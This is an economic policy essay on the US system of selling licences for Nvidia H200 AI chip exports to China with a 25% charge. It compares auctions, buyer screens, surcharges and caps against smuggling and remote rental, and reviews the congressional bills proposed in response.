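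These checks were meant to stop firms from collecting licences twice and hoarding them. Limits per bidder, like the 15% cap in the Swiss ham auction or the apparent limit of 75,000 chips for each Chinese buyer, need similar checks, because a firm can evade a limit by bidding under several names. McAfee and colleagues suspected that some New Zealand bidders did this. Bidders in these tenders did not have to say what they would do with the goods, since the government had no reason to care how shirts and cars were used.

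Resale makes it harder still to know who holds a licence. New Zealand at first required approval for each transfer, and the department could refuse any it thought contrary to the scheme's aims. After late 1987 transfers no longer had to go through a government agency, and an informal market among retailers, importers and brokers grew quickly. No agency recorded the prices or quantities. Resale let licences reach the firms that valued them most, but resale of chip licences would let an approved buyer pass its permission to one that BIS had never examined.

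China came closer than any of these countries to what Washington is doing, because it sold permission to export. In the 2000s it limited exports of several industrial raw materials and had its own exporters bid for the quotas for bauxite, fluorspar and silicon carbide. Bidders needed a record of past exports and a minimum amount of capital. Those conditions favoured established firms and gave up much of the openness that made the Swiss wine auctions useful. They also applied to the Chinese seller, whereas an American chip licence depends mainly on the foreign buyer. China dropped the quotas after losing a case at the World Trade Organization in 2012.

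## When the highest bidder is the buyer of most concern

Economists judge a licence auction mainly by whether the licences reach the buyers who value them most. That standard works for goods like ham and windjackets, because a government has no stake in how buyers use them. It does have a stake in how buyers use export-controlled chips, so a good allocation puts the chips where they do the least harm. The two standards conflict when the buyer with the most dangerous use will also pay the most, as a state-funded weapons laboratory might.

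### Three buyers and 100,000 chips

Suppose Washington caps sales to China at 100,000 chips, each sold at a fixed price of $30,000. A firm with military links wants 60,000 and would pay up to $55,000 for each. Cloud resellers, which rent out computing power, want 60,000 at up to $48,000. Consumer firms, such as shopping sites, want 80,000 at up to $42,000. A licence for one chip is therefore worth $25,000 to the military-linked firm, $18,000 to a reseller and $12,000 to a consumer firm. The government auctions the licences, and every winner pays the highest losing bid.

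| Rule | Military-linked firm gets | Resellers get | Consumer firms get | Licence price | Treasury collects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open auction | 60,000 | 40,000 | None | $18,000 | $1.8 billion |
| Military-linked firm barred | None | 60,000 | 40,000 | $12,000 | $1.2 billion |
| Limit of 20,000 per company | 20,000 | 60,000 | 20,000 | $12,000 | $1.2 billion |
| Surcharge of $10,000 on the military-linked firm, $4,000 on resellers | 60,000 | 40,000 | None | $14,000 | $2.16 billion |
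| Surcharge of $15,000 on the military-linked firm, $4,000 on resellers | None | 60,000 | 40,000 | $12,000 | $1.44 billion |

Barring the military-linked firm costs the Treasury $0.6 billion, or $10,000 for each chip the firm would have bought. If the other buyers' chips do no harm, barring the firm is worth the cost whenever a chip it owned would do more than $10,000 of damage. A trade economist who counted only the buyers' valuations would call this wasteful, because it moves chips to buyers who value them less.

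These figures assume the chip price stays at $30,000. A single seller free to set its price would charge $48,000 and take the licence revenue itself, for the reason Krishna gave. If Washington took 25% of sales instead, barring the military-linked firm would lower the seller's most profitable price to $42,000. The Treasury would lose $150 million and the seller $450 million. The H200 arrangement has the same weakness, because the company that vouches for a customer also loses the most when BIS turns that customer away.

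### Auctions in which the winner does harm

*How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1996) studies sales of this kind, starting from the case of Ukraine, which inherited 176 intercontinental missiles when the Soviet Union broke up. Several countries wanted such weapons. The United States and Russia had no use for them but feared who might get them, and both rewarded Ukraine for disarming. American aid in 1994 included $350 million for dismantling the arsenal.

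In a model by Jehiel and colleagues, a seller has one object, and each buyer suffers a loss that depends on which rival wins it. Suppose one buyer would pay $10 million for the object, and two others would each lose $8 million if that buyer got it. The seller can collect up to $16 million from those two for keeping the object, more than it could earn from a sale. Jehiel and colleagues conclude that the seller earns most by not selling when the harm is much larger than the object's value to buyers.

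For chips, the harm falls on the seller's own country. Jehiel and colleagues mention this case, in which the seller's gain is the price minus the harm, but do not analyse it. Lu, in *When and how to dismantle nuclear weapons*, allows for harm to the seller and finds that the most profitable auction uses entry fees and a reserve price. If no bid meets the reserve, the seller keeps or even destroys the object.

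For the three buyers, this means ranking each bid after subtracting the harm. If a chip does $15,000 of harm with the military-linked firm and $4,000 with a reseller, their bids of $25,000 and $18,000 fall to $10,000 and $14,000. The consumer firms' $12,000 then beats the military-linked firm's $10,000. If a chip instead did $26,000 of harm with the military-linked firm and $13,000 with a consumer firm, the harm would exceed both firms' bids, and the government should sell only the resellers' 60,000 licences.

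A high bid may also be a poor measure of how useful the chips are. *Allocative and Informational Externalities in Auctions and Related Mechanisms* (Jehiel and Moldovanu, 2005) extends the analysis to several objects and to bidders who compete with one another after the auction. The amount such a bidder will pay depends on who would win otherwise. Tencent, for example, might bid for a chip partly to keep it from Alibaba.

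### Screens, limits and resale bans

A screen needs reliable information on who controls each applicant and who will use its chips. Neither is easy to establish in China. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research group, examined organisations that had won more than one AI contract from the Chinese army. Nearly three quarters were civilian firms that reported no state ownership, according to CNAS. A screen for obviously military buyers would pass most of them.

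The excluded firm can also set up a company that looks harmless. In the invented auction, a front company that passed the screen would pay $18,000 for each licence worth $25,000, gaining $420 million on 60,000 chips. In a real case cited by CNAS, researchers found in late 2024 that Huawei had probably used a company called Sophgo to obtain nearly three million chips from TSMC that American rules barred it from buying.

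A limit per buyer is easier for officials to apply, because they only need to know which companies belong together. In the table, each of three resellers wants 20,000 chips, so a limit of 20,000 leaves them unaffected and cuts the military-linked firm from 60,000 chips to 20,000. The limit costs the Treasury as much as a complete ban on the firm. If the firm bids through two more companies, it gets all 60,000 chips and the outcome is the same as in the open auction.

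Both remedies fail if the winners can resell, as New Zealand's bidders could, because the losing firm can then buy from them. Barring that firm lowers the total value buyers get from the chips by $660 million, which is also the total profit available from undoing the allocation through resale. A consumer firm that paid $42,000 for a chip and licence could sell them to the military-linked firm for up to $55,000.

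To enforce a resale ban, officials need to know where each chip is. CNAS suggests that BIS require chips to report their location, and Nvidia has reportedly developed technology that begins to make this possible. Location reports would help detect a chip that moved to a military site, but they wouldn't reveal that an excluded firm was renting a chip remotely, because the chip would stay where the licence says it should be. To rent one, the firm would need only an account with an approved cloud company or one of that company's customers.

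### Surcharges by risk

Surcharges let officials keep the auction and still favour safer buyers, but this requires putting a dollar value on harm. The $15,000 surcharge works because it cuts the military-linked firm's highest bid to $10,000, below what consumer firms offer. With a $10,000 surcharge, the firm could still bid $15,000 and outbid everyone. The surcharge must exceed $13,000 to keep the firm from winning any chips.

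The extra $4,000 charge on resellers makes the failure worse because it weakens the military-linked firm's strongest competitors and lets the firm take 60,000 licences. If officials charged the firm $10,000 and resellers nothing, the resellers would bid $18,000 for their 60,000 licences and leave the firm 40,000.

The $4,000 could be calculated as the expected harm from selling a chip to a reseller. If a chip does $15,000 of harm in the military-linked firm's hands, $4,000 is the right charge when about 27% of the reseller's computing power is likely to reach that firm. Nobody has the data to estimate that share with confidence.

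Officials also have to guess what the buyer will pay. If the military-linked firm's backers raised its limit from $55,000 to $60,000 a chip, it would win all 60,000 chips despite the $15,000 surcharge. A ban does not require this guess. A surcharge set equal to the harm would still compensate the government on average, but money is poor compensation if the harm is a lost battle. The surcharge that fails to stop the firm also raises the most revenue of any rule in the table, so a budget official could easily mistake it for the best one.

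### A flat percentage and the mix of chips

A flat percentage paid by the seller requires no information about buyers, but it doesn't steer chips towards the safer ones. Suppose Nvidia could charge each buyer the most it would pay. After a 25% charge, it would keep $41,250 on a chip sold to the military-linked firm and $31,500 on one sold to a consumer firm. It would keep more from the military-linked firm at any single rate below 100%. If the charge on other sales stayed at 25%, Washington would have to charge more than about 43% on sales to the military-linked firm before Nvidia preferred the consumer firms.

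The form of the charge can also change which chips buyers choose. Suppose a standard chip costs $20,000 and a better one $40,000. A fixed fee of $10,000 raises the prices to $30,000 and $50,000, so the better chip now costs 1.67 times as much as the standard one instead of twice as much, and some buyers switch to it. A 25% charge raises the prices to $25,000 and $50,000, so the better chip still costs twice as much. The economist Rodney Falvey set out this difference in 1979. A licence auction works like the fixed fee, because a licence costs the same whichever chip it covers.

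Randi Boorstein and Robert Feenstra found that American steel imports shifted towards more expensive steel between 1969 and 1974, when foreign mills had agreed to limit the tonnage they sold. The shift imposed a cost on American buyers in addition to the higher prices. A shift towards better goods is a problem for an export control meant to keep the most powerful chips from a rival. A percentage fee is safer here than a fixed fee or an auction by the chip. The apparent limit of 75,000 chips per buyer has the same flaw as the steel limits, because counting chips gives a buyer a reason to fill its allowance with the strongest model available.

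The 25% duty covers only some of the chips that China may now buy. *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026), a guide by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains that the duty applies only to chips within two narrow bands of computing power and memory speed. CNAS found that only the H200 and AMD's MI325X fall within those bands and also qualify for the relaxed licence review. Nvidia's older H100 qualifies for the review but is not subject to the duty. That gives exporters a reason to offer China more H100s, though CNAS assumed that the administration would license only chips subject to the duty. If it licensed all the eligible models, the ceilings would allow 2.3 million H200 equivalents instead of about 900,000.

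A percentage fee also takes the same share of every order's value, but the licence conditions cost more per chip on small orders. If documents, security checks and laboratory tests cost $1 million per application (an invented figure), they add $2,000 a chip to an order of 500 and about $13 a chip to an order of 75,000. Any advantage large buyers have under the H200 arrangement comes mainly from these fixed costs and their power to negotiate.

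### How BIS checked the buyers

BIS seems to have used three of the four remedies. Its rule excludes military users and any company on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's blacklist of foreign organisations. Officials considered a limit per buyer and seem to have applied one. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) keeps the presumption of denial for transfers within China, so an approved buyer would need another licence to pass its chips on, and BIS would probably refuse it. There is no surcharge for risk, so Tencent's chips carry the same 25% charge as a carmaker's.

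Most of the evidence on customers comes from people with an interest in the sale. The exporter must get the customer's screening procedures and list of remote users from the customer and pass them to BIS. According to Mayer Brown, the information on remote users includes legal names, addresses, ownership and intermediaries. BIS requires an independent laboratory to test the chips but does not require an independent body to examine the buyer. It reserved the right to check the exporter's statements by any method it chose.

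Times of AI's *NYT* (2026) recounts that The New York Times found no visible presence at two of the companies BIS had approved to handle H200s. In November 2026 the newspaper reported that the registered Beijing address of New Matrix, a 17-month-old firm with permission to build the chips into servers, was an unlit shell with wires hanging from the ceiling. The property managers had no record of the company. Two of New Matrix's main owners appeared in the records of firms connected to Wise Road, an investment company that Washington had put on the Entity List in 2024. In September the newspaper had reported that the other company's office appeared unused. Analysts linked that company, Maginfra, to Inspur, a server maker also on the Entity List.

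New Matrix was the kind of applicant that careful screening should have caught, although an empty office doesn't prove that a company is a front or that any chips were diverted, and few H200s had reached China by then. Liza Tobin, a former China director at the White House National Security Council, doubted that either Nvidia or the Commerce Department was checking compliance properly, according to Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips*.

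Nvidia had named the two companies in its applications as possible installers of data centre equipment. *中 AI 막는다던 美⋯군사 연계 기업에도 칩 수출 허가* (정, 2026) reported that Nvidia had rated the risk of diversion through them as low. The House Foreign Affairs Committee described the two companies as "possible chip-smuggling fronts". An exporter that would lose the sale by reporting a high risk is badly placed to judge that risk.

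New Matrix would have passed a check against the Entity List, because the list named the investment company and not the new firm. In 2025 BIS adopted a rule that extended the list to companies majority-owned by those on it. Washington suspended the rule for a year, until 9 November 2026, as part of a trade truce with China, so it did not apply during any of the approvals in the published files. The rule might have missed New Matrix anyway, since the reported links were looser than majority ownership. By July BIS had added no names to the list for eight months, according to the political news service Legis1.

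Tencent was the only one of the four named buyers on the Pentagon's list of alleged military companies when BIS granted the licences, as 정 notes. The Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and BYD in June 2026. Being on the list does not bar a company from receiving a licence, but Chris McGuire, who worked on chip controls in the Biden White House, was still surprised that such companies received so many of the approved chips. He questioned whether Commerce had done a proper security review.

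BIS told the Times that it carefully reviews every application for security risks, and pointed to $324 million in penalties for export violations in 2025 and more than 90 new enforcement officers in 2026. But three people with knowledge of the matter told The Information, for *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, that Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. The agency's resources are also modest. Congress budgeted at least $10 million for 2026 to enforce the limits on who may use advanced chips, or about $11 for each chip approved for China.

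### The case for selling widely

Supporters of the sales reject the assumption that every chip in China does harm. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relaxed its review, Kessler said in a BIS press release that controlled H200 sales "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". They argue that Chinese developers who build on Nvidia's chips and software stay tied to American technology, that the income pays for better American chips, and that a refused customer goes to Huawei and helps it improve. In the auction example, such a benefit would act as a discount instead of a surcharge for the buyers who bring it.

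AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025) sets out the administration's case for exporting chips and argues against it. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, equated winning the AI race with market share. The government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for exporting the whole range of American AI, from chips to applications, so that other countries would not adopt a rival's. Officials were thinking of Huawei's 5G networks, which tied the countries that bought them to Huawei's software as well as its equipment. AI chips differ because they can run any developer's model. Of 103 models that Chinese developers created in 2024, 100 were trained on American hardware, so Nvidia's dominance did not keep customers loyal to American models.

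Supporters could reply that those developers would otherwise have trained on Huawei chips, which would have become better and cheaper sooner. This reply becomes stronger as Chinese production grows. But AI Frontiers put Huawei's 2025 output at about 805,000 AI chips, too few even for China's own demand, which suggests that refused customers would mostly have gone without.

AI Frontiers favours renting out computing power from data centres in the United States or allied countries over selling chips. The owner of a rented chip can check who is using it, stop a prohibited project and cut off a customer who turns out to be a front. When a chip is sold, the government has to judge the buyer only once, before delivery. Renting would also bring in steady income, but Beijing might resist it because it would give Chinese companies less independence.

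If the purpose is to keep as many developers as possible on American technology, the approvals so far serve it poorly. Roughly two dozen companies had permission to buy or handle H200s, according to Times of AI, but most Chinese developers work elsewhere. The cheapest way to reach those developers is through cloud resellers, whose customers are the hardest for BIS to check.

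## Whether a charge weakens the security purpose of export control

Selling import licences does not loosen an import limit. Critics of the chip deals think that export controls are different, because their purpose is to keep a rival weak. The argument has four steps:

1. Advanced chips add to China's military strength and its AI capability.
2. Money paid to the Treasury does not undo that harm.
3. A price implies that the harm was acceptable, or that the control was never about security.
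4. Companies and allied governments will then treat export controls as negotiable.

William Reinsch, a trade specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, wrote in his column *Smart Decision or Big Shakedown?* that the 15% deal for the H20 signalled that "U.S. national security is up for sale".

Part of the argument is an objection to selling chips at all, so it applies equally to a free licence. In the invented market, a 25% charge never increased the number of chips that reached China. A charge can therefore weaken security only by changing what officials are willing to license, or how companies and other governments behave afterwards.

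### The harm and the money

The law professors Bloomfield and Gordon (2026) write in *Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering, and How to Save Them* that American chips have helped Chinese developers close the gap, and that recent Chinese models trail American ones by only a few months. It is harder to say how much the licensed H200s add. Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed sales in the quarter to October 2026 would amount to about 96,000 chips at an assumed $25,000 each. CNAS had expected Chinese factories to make the equivalent of 390,000 H200s in 2026, or 97,500 a quarter. Even a modest quarter of licensed sales may therefore have roughly matched China's own output, although some of those chips may not have left Hong Kong.

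Whether money can make up for this depends on the kind of harm. Suppose 100,000 extra chips in China force Washington to spend $3 billion more on cyber defence. In the invented market with one seller, a 25% charge would raise only $1.25 billion, while a 60% charge would cover the full amount. But if the chips help China win a battle, no charge could make up for the loss. Customs duties go into the general budget, so the money would repair the damage only if Congress chose to spend it that way.

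Defenders reply that the levy only has to be better than a free licence. That is a good answer for the H20, which Nvidia had sold to China without a charge until April 2025. It is weaker for the H200 because BIS had been refusing nearly every application, so the alternative to a paid licence was probably no licence.

### Whether a price shows that the control was never serious

Many governments limit the number of hunting permits to protect a herd, and also sell them. They work out how many animals the herd can lose before they sell any permits, so the fee does not show that they are indifferent to the animals. Chip licences could work the same way, with BIS setting a safe number of chips and the Treasury taking a share of what exporters earned on them.

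In the H200 decision, the president announced the permission and the price together, and BIS wrote the technical limits, the conditions on users and the ceiling a month later. According to CSIS, critics of the earlier H20 decision suspected that the payments, or the president's wish for a meeting with Xi, explained why the administration dropped its ban. This does not prove that money drove either decision, but the H200 ceiling is harder to defend as a security judgement because officials set it after the president had agreed to sell.

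### Whether companies and allies now see controls as negotiable

Companies were designing products to fall just under trade limits long before anyone charged for exceptions. Reinsch recalls that in 1983 the United States put tariffs on Japanese motorcycles with engines above 700 cubic centimetres, and within months manufacturers were selling 695cc models. Nvidia similarly designed the H20 to fit under the 2022 and 2023 export limits.

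Bloomfield and Gordon explain the instability of chip controls without mentioning the fee. In 1960 the federal government paid for 65% of American research and development, and companies had little reason to anger their largest backer. By 2024 its share had fallen to 19%. Chinese customers made up more than 20% of sales at Nvidia, Intel and Qualcomm in 2022. Strict controls now cost these companies a lot, so they lobby against them, and policy swings between strict and lax. The chief executives of Nvidia, Micron, Apple and Tesla travelled to Beijing with the president in May 2026.

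A charge has two opposite effects on lobbying. It makes a licence less valuable to the company, which reduces the incentive to lobby, but it also lets the company argue for approval on the grounds of revenue as well as safety.

The effect on allies is harder to judge. Washington has pressed the Netherlands and Japan for years to restrict sales of chipmaking machines to China, which cost their companies money. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced of these machines, expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue in 2026. The Dutch government could fairly ask why it should give up those sales while the United States sells chips and takes a cut. It could ask the same if the H200 licences were free, so the complaint is mainly about the sales. The fee probably makes the complaint easier to voice, because Washington appears to profit from an exception it denies to others.

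### Pricing harm and taking rent

Economists' standard case for charging for a harmful activity is that a tax equal to the damage it does to others makes people take that damage into account, as Arthur Pigou argued in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). If a tonne of soot does $50 of damage, a $50 tax per tonne leads a factory to emit only the tonnes that are worth more than $50 to it. The tax works by discouraging the activity, and any money it raises is a side effect.

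A charge that takes rent, by contrast, does not affect the activity. The H200 duty looks much more like this kind of charge. Huang described no estimate of harm behind the rate, and the duty is the same for every buyer and does not cover the H100.

The duty also depends on a chip's price rather than on how dangerous the chip is. In the invented market, a Chinese limit of 50,000 chips raised the charge on each chip from $12,500 to $13,750, although the chip was no more dangerous. If Nvidia halved its price to compete with Huawei, the charge would halve too.

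A Pigouvian charge on chips would be set per unit of computing power. It would be higher for riskier buyers, and officials would revise it as they learned more about the harm. The 25% duty has none of these features. That doesn't make it harmful, but it means the protection has to come from the ceiling and the checks on buyers.

### When a cap is safer than a price

Washington could replace the ceiling with a Pigouvian charge and let exporters sell as many chips as they liked at that price. Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) shows when this is a bad idea. A government with full information could reach the same result by fixing either the price or the quantity. If it is unsure how strong demand will be, fixing one leaves the other uncertain, and it has to choose between them.

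The table compares the earlier cap of 100,000 chips with the duty of $20,000 in the invented market with many sellers. In this example, buyers are equally likely to be willing to pay $10,000 more or $10,000 less for each chip than officials expected. The gain is what buyers would have paid for the chips minus the cost of supplying them, whoever ends up with it.

| | Cap of 100,000 | Duty of $20,000 |
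|---|---|---|
| Chips sold if demand is strong | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| Chips sold if demand is weak | 100,000 | None |
| Average gain from the sales | $2.5 billion | $3 billion |
| Average harm if every chip does $20,000 | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Average harm if chips do $10,000 each up to 100,000 and $50,000 each beyond | $1 billion | $3 billion |

If every chip does the same harm, the duty's average net benefit, after subtracting the harm, is $0.5 billion higher than the cap's, because the duty lets in more chips when buyers value them highly and fewer when they do not. If the harm jumps past 100,000 chips, the cap's average net benefit is $1.5 billion higher, because half the time the duty lets in 100,000 chips beyond that threshold. Officials could reduce that risk with a duty of $30,000, but the average net benefit would still be only $1.25 billion, against $1.5 billion with the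 cap.

Weitzman's formula covers cases where harm rises steadily. It uses two slopes: how fast the gain from one more chip falls as sales grow, and how fast the harm from one more chip rises. The average advantage of a charge over a cap is the difference between the slopes (gain minus harm) times the variance of demand (a measure of how widely it swings), divided by twice the square of the gain slope. The two methods are equally good when the slopes are equal. In this market the gain slope is 10 cents a chip and the variance is 10,000 squared, or 100 million. With a harm slope of zero, the charge is better by $500 million, as in the table. If each extra chip did 30 cents more harm than the last, the cap would be better by $1 billion.

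Nobody has measured the harm slope for AI chips, but there are reasons to think it is steep over some range. Training a leading AI model takes a very large number of chips working together, so the chips that complete a cluster of that size may matter far more than earlier ones. The American lead also depends on how China's total computing power compares with America's, so it makes sense that BIS tied its ceiling to American sales, although half is a round number and BIS's ratio counts only one chip model at a time. If China could already train any AI model it wanted, extra chips would mostly serve more users, and the harm might rise slowly.

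Uncertainty about the harm doesn't by itself favour a charge or a cap, because it affects both equally. But Robert Stavins showed in *Correlated Uncertainty and Policy Instrument Choice* (1996) that it favours a cap when harm and demand rise together. Chinese companies will probably want more American chips when a new AI technique makes those chips more useful, including to China's army, and a fixed charge would allow the most exports at that moment.

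The planner in Weitzman's model also counts the buyers' gains, which Washington has no reason to do. Leaving them out would make Washington want fewer chips exported, whether it used a fee or a cap. However, a cap limits exports only if officials keep to it, and BIS can raise its ceiling without anyone else's approval.

### The case for selling, and what followed

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made the best-known case for selling AI chips to China in a CNBC interview in July 2025. He said the United States wanted to sell China enough chips for its developers to become addicted to American technology, but only the fourth-best ones. In December, the administration offered to sell China the second-best chips.

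Reinsch calls the broader version of this argument "flood the zone". Its supporters want American chips, models and software to become the world's standard and to take customers from Chinese chipmakers.

Bloomfield and Gordon, who favour stricter controls, think the supporters' other claim, that the sales pay for American research, has some merit. They cite Federal Reserve researchers who found that chip controls cut the market value of American companies by more than $150 billion and sent Chinese buyers to other suppliers. Other studies show that companies spend more on research when they can sell to a larger market. Bloomfield and Gordon accept that losing Chinese sales does not reduce output in the short run, because factories are already full, but they argue that companies plan research years ahead, based on the market they expect to have.

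The argument that chip sales pay for research fits awkwardly with the levy, because the Treasury takes some of that money. Defenders can reasonably reply that a company that keeps 75% of it still has more to spend than one with no licence. Bloomfield and Gordon propose the opposite of Washington's policy, with stricter controls and research tax credits for the companies that lose sales. Companies would have less reason to fight the controls, and China would get fewer chips. The drawback is that taxpayers would subsidise some of the richest companies in the world.

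Events have cast doubt on the idea of keeping China reliant on American chips. Beijing rationed H200 purchases and treated them as relief for companies that were short of chips, while it continued to build its own chip industry. In 2025, Reinsch had expected China to develop its own technology whether Washington withheld chips or flooded the market, though he thought flooding the market might still make American technology the standard elsewhere.

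Defenders can fairly reply that their theory is untested because few chips arrived. Beijing's caution even supports part of it, since a government that saw no threat to its own chipmakers would have had little reason to hold the imports back. But the policy required Beijing to let Chinese companies become dependent on imported chips, so it was always likely to fail.

The American tightening of November 2026 went against the idea of selling widely. The new rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides a large amount of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units on the scale that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses for computing power, which is about 760 H200s. Linked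 data centres count together towards the threshold, and the rule also applies if a data centre takes on such customers after buying the chips. BIS says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule.

Renting chips to Chinese developers keeps them on American technology without giving them the hardware, so a "flood the zone" policy would favour renting. The US government instead made renting harder and left the H200 arrangement in place. The two decisions are consistent only if the aim is to sell China a limited number of older chips and block every route to better ones.

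### Smuggling and remote rental

A smuggler earns the gap between the price inside a capped market and the price elsewhere. In the invented market with many sellers, a chip costs $30,000 abroad. Suppose a smuggler gets paid only for chips that arrive and loses the rest. The more a chip fetches in China, the more shipments the smuggler can afford to lose:

| Rules | Price in China | Gap per chip | Shipments a smuggler can lose and still break even |
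|---|---|---|---|
| Total ban | Up to $60,000 | $30,000 | 50% |
| Cap of 100,000, with or without a 25% charge | $50,000 | $20,000 | 40% |
| 25% charge, no cap | $40,000 | $10,000 | 25% |
| Free trade | $30,000 | None | None |

Under a binding cap, the charge makes no difference to smugglers because it does not change the price in China. Without a cap, the charge itself creates the price gap that smugglers profit from. Smugglers also pay for transport and bribes and risk prison, so the real break-even figures are lower.

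One of the better arguments for licensed sales is that they can replace smuggling. Suppose a smuggled chip costs the smuggler $48,000 in total at any volume. Under a ban, smugglers keep bringing in chips until the price falls to $48,000, which happens at 120,000 chips. If Washington licenses 100,000, smugglers bring in only 20,000. China gets 120,000 chips either way, but with licences most of them go to buyers whom BIS has at least looked at, and the Treasury collects revenue. If the cost of smuggling each chip rises with volume, however, licensed chips replace only some of the smuggled ones and China ends up with more in total. Licensing H200s also does little to deter the smuggling of better chips that Washington will not license.

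Research on ordinary goods confirms that smuggling responds to the size of the gap. Raymond Fisman and Shang-Jin Wei (2004), in *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion*, compared the exports to China that Hong Kong recorded with the imports from Hong Kong that China recorded. Without evasion, the two figures should roughly match. They found that when the Chinese tax on a product was one percentage point higher, the amount missing from China's records was about 3% larger. Much of the evasion came from declaring goods as similar products with a lower tax, which is one reason BIS's laboratory tests are useful.

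Quotas also lead firms to send goods through other countries. *The Rise and Fall of (Chinese) African Apparel Exports* (Rotunno, Vézina and Wang, 2013) studies the quotas that once limited China's clothing sales to the United States. African countries could sell clothing there without quotas, and their exports grew quickly, partly because Chinese firms were sending goods through them. When the quotas ended, African exports fell.

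The same thing seems to be happening with chips, though the quantities are very uncertain. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated in a 2025 report for CNAS that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with 140,000 as the middle figure. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips into China, but he maintained that the company had complied with the controls (Mollman and Feldman 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Federal investigators were also examining whether companies had illegally rerouted chips, and the Commerce Department had placed restrictions on seven Asian firms (Nash 2026, *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties*).

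Renting chips remotely exploits the same price gap at much less risk. A Chinese company that would have to pay $50,000 for a chip at home can rent one in a country where it sells for $30,000, and the chip never has to enter China. Bloomfield and Gordon write that Chinese AI companies gained access to billions of dollars' worth of advanced Nvidia chips this way after the Trump administration dropped its predecessor's worldwide licensing plan.

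Until the November rule, much of this rental was a lawful alternative to importing. Closing that route increases the reward for smuggling, so stricter rental rules need stricter enforcement against smugglers.

### Congress's answer

Many members of Congress had lost confidence in the administration's judgement before the scandal that briefly cost Huang his job in November 2026. In October 2025 the Senate passed the GAIN AI Act, which would have required chipmakers to fill American orders before selling abroad, as part of its version of the annual defence bill (Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025)). Nvidia lobbied against the measure with White House support, and the final bill left it out. The office of its sponsor, the Republican senator Jim Banks, says that BIS put the act's main principles into the H200 rule (Office of Senator Jim Banks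 (2026)).

Banks and the Democrat Elizabeth Warren introduced the Senate version of a stronger bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, on 30 April 2026. Supporters such as FDD Action (2026), the lobbying arm of a think tank that favours tough policies on China, said it would give Congress more oversight of chip sales. An amendment that Brian Mast offered to the House defence bill in June 2026, U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), sets out a closely matching scheme in detail:

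- **Notice.** BIS would send two committees each proposed licence at least 30 days before approving it, with the number of chips, the buyer and the conditions. It would have to certify that the sale would not harm national security or the American lead in total computing power.
- **Veto.** Congress could block the licence by passing a joint resolution within the 30 days.
- **Reset.** Existing licences for China would end, and BIS would refuse new ones until two weeks after the administration had sent Congress a strategy for winning the AI race.
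- **Ban.** BIS would have to refuse every licence for chips well above the H200's power, and for most new data-centre chips that went on sale after 1 January 2026.

The case for selling rests mainly on the claim that China would slow its own chipmaking if it could buy American chips, and the strategy would have to assess whether that is true. The amendment keeps the 25% duty and does not provide for refunding what importers have already paid on chips whose licences would end. A blocking resolution could specify only the number of chips and the buyer, so Congress would leave the price to the administration.

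The veto power is weak because a joint resolution needs the president's signature, or two thirds of both chambers to override him. Congress has had a similar power over arms sales since the 1970s and has never stopped a sale by passing such a resolution. The 30-day notice may matter more, because it would let outsiders question a buyer like New Matrix before BIS approved the licence instead of months afterwards.

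By July 2026 Senate leaders planned to add the bill, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act to their version of the defence bill (Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026)). The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sent abroad. The MATCH Act would give the Netherlands, Japan and other partners 150 days to align their controls on chipmaking machines with American ones. Beijing denounced the three measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026)).

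On 12 November House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a consensus for limiting chip exports was growing in Congress (Reuters, *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction*, 2026). Opponents wanted to keep chip provisions out of the defence bill. Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, argued in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) that leaving them out would protect American technology without hurting the chip industry. Derek Scissors and Audrye Wong disagreed in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* (2026), written for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. They accused Washington of knowingly protecting loopholes that China could exploit.

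Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, first backed the measures on 3 December (*Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, Political Wire, 2026). The sponsors had needed his approval last to add all three to the defence bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Neither chamber had voted on the final text by 4 December, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

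In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Darrell West of the Brookings Institution said the president would have to sign the bill because he wants the military spending in it. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety advocacy group, put the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass at up to 65%.

The version Faisal describes would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. H200 sales could therefore continue with the 25% charge if BIS, Congress and Beijing all allowed them. Huang is willing to pay 25% on Blackwell sales too, but Washington could not license those sales at any price until the ban ended.

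## Licence fee, export tax or user fee: what the law allows

The US government collects its 25% charge on H200 chips when they enter the United States, although it is in effect charging for permission to export them. It collects the money at import because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and a 2018 statute forbids fees for considering export licence applications. A 1962 law, however, lets the president put duties on imports that threaten national security. No court has decided whether collecting the charge at import is enough to make it lawful.

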